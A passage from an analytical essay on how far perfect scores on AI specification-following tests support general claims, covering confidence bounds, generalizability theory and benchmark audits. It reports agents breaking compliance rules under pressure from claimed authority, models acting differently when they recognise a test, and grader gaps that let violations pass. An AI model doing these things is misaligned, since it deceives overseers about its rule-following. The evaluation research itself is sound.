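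The gap between the two models was 17 points overall but almost 30 in the section on doing the best work, so GPT-4o's weakness there goes beyond its generally lower scores. Guo and Wolfe recommend comparing models within a section instead of relying on the absolute scores. They expected newer models to do somewhat better because OpenAI has changed the document since it trained the older ones.

The results for single clauses are much less informative, because the test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average (596 prompts for 225 clauses). If a model passes all three prompts for a clause, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that clause is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A model that violated the clause half the time would pass all three prompts one time in eight.

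A model will get perfect scores on many clauses by luck. Suppose each clause had three prompts and a model had an 11% chance of failing each prompt, which matches GPT-5 Thinking's overall failure rate. It would pass all three prompts for 70% of the clauses, or about 159 of them, even though its failure rate on every clause would be 11%.

### A rule that most models break

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules, but they found suitable rules from only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Google rules date from 2022 and were for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The three sets contain 118 statements, each tested with 20 prompts written with help from GPT-4.1.

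For the main result, each developer's own model both wrote the responses and judged whether they followed that developer's rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The gap of "nearly 20%" that Ahmed and colleagues report is the difference between Anthropic and Google. It doesn't measure transfer between domains, because the rules, prompts, model and judge all differ between the two developers.

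They also tested models on other developers' rules, and two of OpenAI's rules show how the comparison between models works in practice.

One of OpenAI's rules says that a refusal should usually be a single sentence with a brief apology and no preaching. The GPT models followed this rule well, but most others, including the Claude models, did badly. The Claude models followed OpenAI's rules as a whole better than the GPT models did, so a tester would have expected them to score high on this one too.

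Another rule, on preventing imminent harm, requires the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored low on it. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, found that the judges had marked down responses that explained how to perform CPR, and concluded that the rule was badly worded. The low scores came from the rule, as a drop across most models would suggest, and don't show that the models ignore people in danger.

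Anthropic describes a larger search for such problems, in which participants in its fellows programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from four developers often responded very differently from one another, and the scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specification the researchers examined. Models can therefore also differ because they interpret an ambiguous rule differently. A tester who finds an unusually large drop in score should check the rule's wording before attributing the drop to the model.

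### Task success and compliance in five regulated areas

Agents can break rules while completing a task, even if the result looks right. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAC-Bench, which measures task success and compliance separately. It turns 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards into 4,128 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent works with simulated databases, files and other software, and a log records every action. An auditor then checks the log for violations, such as skipped encryption or access to restricted data.

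The compliance rate gives serious rules more weight. For each run, the auditor adds up the weights of the broken rules and divides by the total weight of the rules that apply. The compliance rate is one minus the average of these values. A rate of 35% therefore means that at most 35% of the runs had no violations.

Under neutral conditions, GPT-5 had a compliance rate of 99.1% and Claude 3.5 had 99.2%. When a request claimed the authority of a senior executive, GPT-5 fell to 40.2% and Claude 3.5 to 78.5%. The domains and rules were the same, so the drop came from the claim of authority. The models' nearly identical scores under neutral conditions did not predict that GPT-5 would fall much further than Claude 3.5.

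The main results combine authority with an urgent deadline.

| Model | Task success | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5 ranked first of 12 models in task success and fourth in compliance, while Claude 3 ranked eighth in task success and first in compliance. Ranking the two by task success alone would put them in the wrong order for a regulated business.

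Zhao and colleagues break down compliance under high pressure by area for five models. "DevOps" refers to running and updating software systems.

| Model | Privacy | DevOps | Code security | Finance | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 35% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 25% | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 15% | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15% | 10% | 35% | 15% | 35% |
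| DeepSeek-V3 | 15% | 15% | 25% | 12% | 32% |

Every model did better in code security and ethics than in the other three areas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that privacy and DevOps are harder because their rules require a series of steps, such as making a backup before a change, which agents under pressure tend to skip. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each scored exactly 25 points lower in DevOps than in code security. By the test described above, DevOps looks like a harder area rather than one where a particular model failed. But Llama-3.1-70B lost 71% of its code security score and Claude 3.5 lost 42%, so this conclusion depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage.

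Claude 3.5 scored highest in every area except ethics, where it fell behind GPT-4o. Its ethics score was ten points lower than its code security score, while the other four models scored the same or higher in ethics. A model's expected score in an area is its average over the five areas, plus the difference between that area's average and the average of the whole table. For Claude 3.5 in ethics, this is 45% plus 12.5 points, or 57.5%, and the actual score is 7.5 points lower. DeepSeek-V3's code security score is 5.9 points below its expected score, and the other 23 scores are within about 5 points of theirs.

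Most of the variation in this table therefore comes from some areas being harder and some models being better in general. The figures behind the exceptions may also be less precise than they look. Twenty-two of the 25 figures in the table are multiples of five, although Zhao and colleagues report their other results to a tenth of a point. If they rounded the table's figures to the nearest five, Claude 3.5's drop from code security to ethics could be as small as five points.

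The agent framework mattered about as much as the domain. Under the combined pressure, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 38.5% in AutoGen, which divides the work among several agents, and 72.1% in ReAct, where a single agent reasons before each action. That 34-point gap is larger than the 30-point gap between GPT-4o's best and worst domains. A company that changes the framework while moving a model to a new domain won't know which change caused a drop in compliance.

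### Airline, retail and telecom

The τ²-bench benchmark tests agents in customer service. The agent receives a company's written policy and tools to read and change the company's records, while another language model plays the customer. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy, and others require it to make a permitted change. The agent succeeds if the final records and its statements to the customer are correct.

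In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT 5.4 four times on every task in three domains. The first row of the table gives the average success rate of a single run. The next three rows give pass^4, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four runs.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, all tasks | 64.0% | 80.0% | 38.4% |
| Four runs, all tasks | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
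| Four runs, tasks that require a refusal | 75.0% | 85.7% | 44.2% |
| Four runs, tasks that require a change | 19.2% | 57.9% | 4.2% |

The overall figures depend partly on each domain's mixture of tasks. Tasks that require a refusal are easier in every domain, and they make up almost half of the airline tasks but only 7 of the 114 retail tasks. If all three domains had the airline mixture, the four-run figures would be 46% for airline, 71% for retail and 23% for telecom. Retail would be even further ahead, though its refusal rate is based on only seven tasks.

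Telecom remains far behind with either mixture. GPT 5.4 may follow policies less well when the subject is phones, but the telecom policy also differs in what it requires. Steps have to come in a certain order in 54.0% of its requirements, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy and 3.6% in the retail policy. The agent also has to guide customers through some actions that only they can take.

Kang and colleagues provide evidence that the order of steps is the main difficulty. They turned each policy into a flowchart and had a second copy of GPT 5.4 track the conversation on it and give the agent the next required step before each reply. The share of tasks completed in all four runs rose to 61.4% in telecom, about the same as in retail (61.4%) and airline (62.0%). The flowchart came from the same policy the agent already had, so it mostly added structure and a record of progress.

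A smaller experiment on 40 telecom tasks supports this interpretation. Without help, the agent completed 25.0% of the tasks in all four runs. This rose to 35.0% when the second copy had only the policy text, and to 67.5% with the flowchart. The agent therefore seems to do poorly in telecom largely because its ability to follow one type of specification does not carry over to another. Some of the remaining failures may come from unclear policies or faulty tasks.

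These results don't show whether other models have the same drop, because Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, ran the retail and telecom tasks only with GPT 5.4. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the airline tasks. Without a guard, Sonnet completed 72% of those tasks in all four runs, Gemini completed 48%, and GPT 5.4 completed 46%. A phone company that chose Sonnet because of its airline score would be assuming that the model's 26-point lead over GPT 5.4, measured on 50 tasks, also holds for a policy full of ordered steps.

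## How many types and domains must be sampled to support a general claim?

Suppose the company in the JSON example extends its test to 1,000 support messages and the model passes on every one. If the messages are a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for support messages is 0.3%. The company knows no more than before about travel bookings or patients' questions, because the test still covers one domain.

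Predicting the result in a new domain requires knowing how much results vary between domains. The usual estimate of this variance divides the sum of the squared distances from the average by the number of domains minus one. With only one domain, this is zero divided by zero, so the estimate is undefined no matter how many cases were tested in that domain.

### Counting domains instead of cases

The zero-failure bound also applies when the units are domains. The tester draws k domains at random from a list of all the domains the claim covers and runs a test in each, with the same size and pass mark, such as 100 cases with no failures allowed. If the model passes in every domain, the 95% upper bound on the share of domains in which it would fail the test is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

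| Domains drawn, all passed | Share of domains in which the model could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing more cases per domain makes each pass stronger evidence, but it doesn't change the bounds in the table. SpecBench and MAC-Bench cover five domains each, so a perfect score on either would still leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of domains where the model fails. That bound holds only if the five domains are a random sample.

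Cases from one domain can resemble each other, like those from one template in the JSON test. For a model that passes 200 cases in each of five domains, the bound on the failure rate for individual cases is 0.3% if the domain makes no difference, and 45% if the model passes either every case in a domain or none.

A short list of domains helps because the company can test all of them, and then the choice of domains adds no uncertainty. If the company plans only 12 uses and tests five drawn at random, the model could pass in all five and still fail in four of the other seven. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) similarly treats the four domains of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, as fixed, to avoid having to estimate the variation between domains from only four of them. A result obtained this way applies only to those four domains.

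A tester can cover all six specification types, so they can be treated as fixed too. But the individual requirements within a type are endless, and the table applies to them as well. If IFEval's 25 constraint templates were a random sample of format constraints, a model that always met all 25 could still fail on 11% of the rest. The templates are not a random sample, because they include only constraints that a program can check.

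Testing six types in each of five domains gives 30 combinations but samples only five domains. Even if the model passes all 30, it could still fail on at least one type in 45% of all domains.

### Domains chosen for convenience

Sampling domains at random requires a list of them, which testers rarely have. They usually pick domains with plenty of data, clear rules and outputs that are easy to grade. These are also the easiest domains to train models on, so models may well do better there than elsewhere.

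Suppose the company has 20 planned uses, eight of which involve steps in a fixed order. A random draw of five uses would miss all eight about 5% of the time, but a tester who picks the five uses with the tidiest records might miss them every time. For instance, testing only on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench would have missed GPT 5.4's trouble with ordered steps.

Convenient domains also tend to resemble each other. Splitting customer support into returns, deliveries and invoices turns one domain into three and lowers the formula's result from 95% to 63%, although the tester has learned nothing about travel. It is safer to define the domains before testing, at the same level of detail as the planned claim.

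### Variance components and the coefficient

When models fail some cases, an analyst can measure how much the choice of domain affects scores. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological tests in 1972, splits the variation in scores into variance components. There are four components if several models are tested in the same domains.

- The model component measures how much the models differ in their average over all domains.
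- The domain component measures how much the domains differ in difficulty for all models alike.
- The pairing component measures how far a model's score in a domain departs from what its own average and the domain's difficulty would predict. This is the interaction that showed up in model D's extra drop in travel planning.
- The case component measures the remaining variation between single cases.

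The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a ranking of the models would hold up in another sample of domains. With k domains and n cases in each, it is

model / (model + pairing/k + case/(k × n)).

It runs from 0 to 1. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the general rule behind the formula, which counts each interaction with the thing being measured as error and divides it by the number of conditions the score averages over.

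In an invented example, the variance components are 25 for the model, 100 for the pairing and 1,600 for the case, all in squared percentage points. The case component is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the pass rate is 80%.

| Domains | Cases per domain | Pairing error | Case error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
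| 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.87 |

Increasing the number of cases in one domain from 100 to 1,000 raises the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.20, and adding more cases cannot raise it further. Spreading the original 100 cases over ten domains raises it to 0.49. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling for tests that use language models as graders, where adding test items does not reduce the effect of which model is paired with which grader.

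The formula omits the domain component because every model in the comparison is tested on the same easy and hard domains, but a claim about one model's level of adherence has to account for it. If the domain component is 36, the margin of error on a model's general pass rate is about 23 points with 1,000 cases from one domain and about 8 points with 100 cases from each of ten domains.

An analyst can use the components to calculate the coefficient for tests that nobody has run, which is called a decision study. Hung (2026) did this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* for prompts that ask models what they prefer, such as whether they would accept being shut down. Averaged over five ways of asking, the coefficient was 0.348, so the error was 1.87 times as large as the component of interest. To reach a coefficient of 0.80, the error must fall to 0.25 times that component,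 which takes about 7.5 times as many ways of asking, or 38. The study came out of a short research sprint and doesn't concern adherence, but the arithmetic is the same for domains.

These components, like the correlation between cases from one template, can't be estimated from perfect scores, so the estimates have to come from a harder test or from weaker models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in deployment.

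### Five models on four safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Six leading models answered the questions directly and through three kinds of harness, producing 60,112 scored responses.

The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. The coefficient for the average over all four benchmarks was 0.251. A decision study estimated that it would rise to 0.51 if the number of benchmarks increased from four to 12 and the number of set-ups from four to eight.

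In a second breakdown in the same paper, the pairing accounts for only 1.9% of the variance. This breakdown uses single responses, and 77.6% of the variance is among responses from the same model, benchmark and harness. Another 15.1% comes from differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. The 58.8% figure seems to exclude those differences in difficulty, since the pairing could hardly account for most of a total that included an effect eight times its size.

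The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in single responses overall, but it had large effects in opposite directions on some models. A harness called map-reduce splits a question into parts and sends each part to the model in a separate call, usually without the answer options. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A tester who sampled many domains with one harness would have missed these effects.

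These estimates are very uncertain. The coefficient is based on five models, because Gringras had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results. The coefficient's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anything from useless to good. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and another method that can include all six models gives 0.37. Tens of thousands of responses don't reduce this uncertainty much because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, the estimate of how much systems differ depends on the number of systems. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single safety score to decide on a release, but does not claim that such a score is worthless.

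The four benchmarks also test different kinds of behaviour, so they are closer to specification types than to domains. A language model grades one benchmark, while the other three have multiple-choice answers, and this difference may account for some of the pairing component.

### 29 models and one general factor

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas, such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed how 29 models answered 428 of the exam's multiple-choice questions and found that one general ability dominated the results.

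Sharma and colleagues found no evidence that domains such as mathematics and biology require separate abilities. If they did, some models would do well on the mathematics questions and others on the biology questions, so questions from one domain would have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the models. The domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the three main patterns. In simulations of models with a single ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and only a value above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of separate abilities.

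The simulations also show that this analysis could have missed separate abilities that were closely correlated. If groups of domains had relied on separate abilities with a correlation of 0.8, it would have detected them 79% of the time, but only about a third of the time if the correlation were 0.9.

One of the study's four checks gave a different answer. Across pairs of domains, the models' rankings had a median correlation of 0.43, whereas simulations with a single ability gave 0.68 on average and produced a value that low only 0.6% of the time. The models' order therefore changes between domains more than a single ability would predict. A buyer interested in one subject still has some reason to look at the scores for that subject, although the smaller domains have only about 20 questions each.

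### Does capability generalize better than adherence?

There are reasons to expect that following specifications generalizes less well than capability does. The correct answer to a chemistry question doesn't depend on who asks, and reasoning helps in most subjects. But a specification can require something arbitrary or something that conflicts with the model's training, and developers differ in how they train models to refuse requests or resist pressure. Some of the earlier results fit this explanation. Two equally capable models had a large gap on IFBench, and GPT-5 ranked first on MAC-Bench for task success but not for compliance. However, Gringras cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability.

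The two variance studies are not enough to decide the question. Their figures can't be compared directly, because the 58.8% is a share of the variance in average scores and the 3.5% is a share of the variation in answer patterns. The exam also used one question format and one grading method, which removes two sources of variation that the safety benchmarks had.

A wide range of ability among the models also makes any general factor look stronger, and Sharma and colleagues included models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. In the invented example, increasing the model component from 25 to 100 raises the coefficient for ten domains of 100 cases from 0.68 to 0.90, even though the pairing component stays the same. Neither study made a fair comparison, which would give the same models a capability test and an adherence test in the same domains, with the same kind of grader.

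### Sharing information between domains

A tester with results from several domains can analyse each domain separately or treat all the cases as coming from one source. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023), an engineering paper about monitoring structures, calls these no pooling and complete pooling. A hierarchical model is a compromise called partial pooling. The tester estimates a success rate for each domain but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, so results in one domain also affect the estimates for the others.

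*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides domains such as coding into subdomains such as basic Python and data science, and estimates the reliability of language models.

1. Each subdomain has its own success rate.
2. The success rates within a domain come from a common distribution with an average μ and a strength ν. A high ν means that the subdomains are very similar.
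3. The test results update μ and ν as well as the separate rates. A subdomain with few cases relies more on the results from the others.
4. The operational profile supplies the weights for combining the subdomains and domains into an overall figure.

The weight given to each test can affect the average score more than the choice of model does. On two reading tests, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If nine tenths of the use resembles BoolQ and the rest resembles RACE-H, the weighted averages are 87% for GPT-4o and 89% for Sonnet. If the proportions are reversed, they are 59% and 85%. GPT-4o's low RACE-H score may be a mistake, because the paper's description of its charts ranks GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on that test, while its table gives Haiku 85.9%.

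A perfect score does not determine ν, which sets the correlation between results from the same domain, r = 1/(ν + 1). Suppose again that a model passes all 200 cases in each of five randomly drawn domains, and that the success rates of all domains come from a common distribution of this kind. The 95% upper bound on the average failure rate then depends on the value the analyst assumes for ν.

| Assumed strength ν | Correlation r | Bound on the average failure rate |
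|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.3% |

Every row uses the same 1,000 passes, so a bound of 0.5% mostly reflects an assumption that domains are alike.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show this kind of dependence by allowing a range of priors and reporting the highest and lowest results. In their standard settings, the expected value of ν before the test can range from 0.04 to 25. Fixing ν at the two ends of that range in the invented test would give bounds of about 40% and 1.1%.

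They also assume that whole domains are independent of each other, on the grounds that coding and law draw on different skills, so passes in coding never change the estimate for law. Until someone runs a test in law, their standard settings put the expected success rate there anywhere from 8% to 92%. The general factor in Humanity's Last Exam suggests that assuming independence is too cautious for capability, but nobody has good evidence about adherence. Users who disagree with the assumption can place both domains under a common parent, but they then have to say how similar the two are, which is the same question about ν one level up.

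The paper's experiments don't include a perfect score. The best result on any test was about 91%, and the simulations used a true success rate of 58.6%. With that many failures in the data, the choice of prior made little difference in the larger samples, so the experiments don't show how the method behaves when there are no failures and the prior matters most.

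## Can the grader, the test or the surrounding system produce a perfect score?

A model with a substantial failure rate can get a perfect score if the grader overlooks violations, if the model has seen the test answers, or if the software around the model removes its mistakes before anyone counts them. The bounds on the failure rate don't account for this, because they assume that the model met the specification by itself in every recorded pass.

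### A grader that misses violations

Suppose the grader detects a share s of all violations. If the model fails each case with probability p, the grader records a failure with probability sp, so the probability of no recorded failures in n cases is (1 − sp)^n. The zero-failure formula therefore gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on sp, and so roughly 3/(ns) on p.

| Share of violations the grader notices | 95% upper bound after 100 recorded passes |
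|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 30% |

False alarms don't loosen the bound, because a grader that fails some good responses only makes a perfect score less likely.

The tester has to measure s, for instance by having people collect violations and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches 35 out of 50, the estimate of s is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If s is 56%, the bound rises to just over 5%. An F1 score, which Goldstein and colleagues report for their judge, combines missed violations with false alarms, so it doesn't determine s. An F1 score of 0.73 for detecting violations is compatible with any s from about 57% to 100%.

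The formula also assumes that the grader is equally likely to detect every violation. The program in the JSON example detects every missing field but never detects a wrong order number. Since s is zero for wrong order numbers, they could occur at any rate, however many outputs pass.

### Why more cases don't settle disagreements between graders

A language model that grades free text can be lenient towards one model and strict towards another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this with about 350,000 judgements. Nine language models graded the responses of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) to four sets of questions. They scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

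The error in comparing systems has several parts, and these are the two that matter most here:

(system × case)/number of cases + (system × grader)/number of graders.

The second part measures how far a grader's marks for one system differ from what that system's average and the grader's general strictness would predict. It doesn't depend on the number of cases, so with a single grader the generalizability coefficient can't rise above system/(system + system × grader), whether the test has 30 cases or 30,000.

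On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this ceiling was 0.60 when calculated with all nine graders, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, it rose to 0.80 on MT-Bench and was higher on the other three sets. How much the ceiling matters in practice therefore depends on the graders, but no choice of graders removes it.

Adding a second grader can help more than adding many cases. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two graders with 30 cases reached the same coefficient, 0.75, as one grader with 77 cases. Graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, but mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders needed.

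Having a grader compare two responses side by side raised the ceiling to 0.986, although a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. But a grader can pick the better of two responses even when both break the specification. Giving the same responses to a second grader is a more useful check on a perfect adherence score. The study's graders judged general quality, so graders may well disagree less about a clear pass-or-fail rule.

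### Errors hidden among faulty questions

Many tests contain questions that have no answer or whose answer key is wrong. When models stop improving at about 95% on such a test, developers tend to blame the remaining failures on the questions and move on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) checked whether this was justified for 15 older benchmarks.

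1. They gave the questions, in many cases a random sample, to several leading models.
2. They inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key.
3. If the question was sound but the key was wrong, they corrected the key.
4. If the question was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they removed it.

"Platinum benchmarks" are benchmarks from which faulty questions have been removed, so that a score of 100% should be attainable. One removed question begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

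Removing 27 of the 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, and correcting the answer key for three reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures came from faults in the test. On the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those failures were real.

Some of the real errors followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had no remainder. It correctly calculated that 4,422 pupils on buses with six seats need 737 buses, then answered 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer is a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

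The models date from January 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, did best, with an average error rate of 0.75% and no errors on ten of the 15 sets. Mistral Small did worst, at 11.09%. Almost every model made mistakes on almost every set except the simplest arithmetic.

This method of cleaning misses an error in the key when every model gives the same wrong answer. Nobody inspects the question, and the wrong answer continues to count as a pass. Cleaning also removes unclear questions, so a perfect score on a platinum benchmark puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for clear questions, while customers also send contradictory and incomplete messages.

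A perfect score is a reason for suspicion if nobody has removed the test's errors. In one SVAMP problem, you have 14 bags of cookies and are asked how many bags you have, but the answer in the key is 2. To score 100%, a model has to answer 2, either by guessing what the writer meant to ask or by having seen the key.

### Policy tests that fail compliant behaviour

Company policies are harder to turn into test cases than arithmetic because they leave more room for interpretation. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which GPT 5.4 had trouble with ordered steps. It found 15 unclear points in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

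One airline clause tells the agent to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents usually interpreted this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, so they withheld the compensation. In the answer key, the correct action is to grant it anyway. In the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models together passed only one of 24 runs.

Unclear rules affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on these seven and 64.5% on the rest, while the two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven. Cao argues that difficulty can't explain the lower scores, because GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest drop. With only seven tasks, this evidence is suggestive at best. The audit also looked for affected tasks among those with failed runs, which lowers the affected tasks' average score whatever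 caused the failures.

The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but did not change the policy. It resolved the same unclear clause in opposite ways for two of the tasks. A pass on tasks like these partly means that the model's interpretation happened to match the annotator's.

No retail task was affected. The tools that change retail orders have 32 built-in policy checks, compared with 18 for the airline, and they reject the actions where the two unclear points would matter. A high retail score is therefore partly due to the tools.

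In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests in which a model applies written rules to a case. In some, a mistake in the answer key or the grader caused correct answers to be marked as failures.

- RuleArena Tax tells the model to enter zero on a line of a tax form if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key left this rule out. In one case, the key expects a refund of $387, but the taxpayer actually owes $703. The omission affects 27 of 300 answers.
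- The grader for the tax questions in LegalBench deletes decimal points before it reads a number, so it reads $259,487.13 as about $26 million. When Xiao and Cai corrected the grader, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 points for each of three models, with no change to the responses.
- PolicyGuardBench sometimes gives identical inputs different labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of the 11,545 test records wrong, so its score can't exceed 99.5%.

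Test faults that lower scores can't directly produce a perfect one. But they make it impossible to get a perfect score honestly, so a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test with these faults is training it to break the rules.

### Checks that let violations pass

The same audit also found the opposite fault. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, the agent has to tell each manager what the requested equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies that omitted or reversed the budget decision, and these received full marks as long as they contained the right totals. Another task in the same test asks for the passwords of several users, and a file that repeats one valid record passes the check.

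WorkArena++, which tests agents on business software, has a scheduling task that allows at most one hour between requests. The task's checking program allows up to 24 hours, and it accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. An agent could therefore break the one-hour rule every time and still get a perfect score on it, as long as no gap exceeded 24 hours.

A grader can also produce a perfect score by leaving out failures. ConditionalQA's official program counts only questions for which it finds a response, so if the software discards a malformed output, that question is left out of the total. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and produced nothing usable for the other 40 would score 100%.

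Checking only the final result can miss errors that cancel out. One reference program in DeonticBench, a test of legal reasoning, counts a taxpayer's dependent father twice and omits the taxpayer when adding up exemptions. The total is still the correct $4,000 because each exemption is $2,000.

Xiao and Cai wrote the faulty replies and schedules themselves and chose tests whose code they could inspect. Their examples show that violations can pass, but not how often models exploit these gaps. Before running any model, a tester can likewise give the grader, for each requirement, a response that breaks it and confirm that every such response fails.

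### Cases seen in training and tests used too often

A model may have seen the test during training, a problem known as contamination. If it memorized the answers to some cases, passing them provides no evidence about new cases. If a model had seen 60 of 100 cases, the other 40 passes would give an upper bound of 7.2% on its failure rate, and if it had seen all 100, there would be no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many cases the model has seen, because most developers don't publish their training data. Training on the same constraints with different prompts, as developers have done for IFEval, also raises a score, even if no test case has leaked.

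One defence is to change the test cases so that a memorized answer fails. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. It numbered the disks randomly instead of by size, so a solution copied from the internet would move the wrong disks.

Reusing a test has a similar effect even if the model never sees the cases. Suppose the company's tester runs the 100 messages, finds four failures, rewrites the prompt to fix them and reruns the test, repeating this until every message passes. The final prompt fits these 100 messages, but nobody knows how much it helps with others. Dividing the 5% by the number of prompts would correct for choosing among prompts fixed in advance, but it isn't enough here because the results of earlier runs shaped the later prompts.

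*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often systems that improve themselves automatically accept changes that are not real improvements. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest. The system used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples every time to decide whether to accept a change. The researchers then tested each accepted change on 50,000 other examples. Depending on the rule for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

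Their own rule reduced this to zero, with almost the same final performance. Under this rule, the model that proposes changes receives only the test's decision to accept or reject each one, not the scores. The rule also requires more evidence as the search goes on, because it divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With a total permitted error of 5%, eight candidates per round and two changes accepted so far, each comparison in the tenth round is allowed an error of about two billionths. If half of that goes to the test for improvement, a new version that does no worse on any case must do better on at least 30 cases to pass.

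Once a prompt passes every case, no further change can produce such a gain on that test, so the tester needs new cases to show whether a change helps. The experiment concerned a classification program, so the 20.7% is not an estimate for prompts that ask a model to follow a specification.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which can raise or lower the score.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

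ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both used the same model and games, but with different harnesses.

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long. These are the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

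| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 rather than $26,000.

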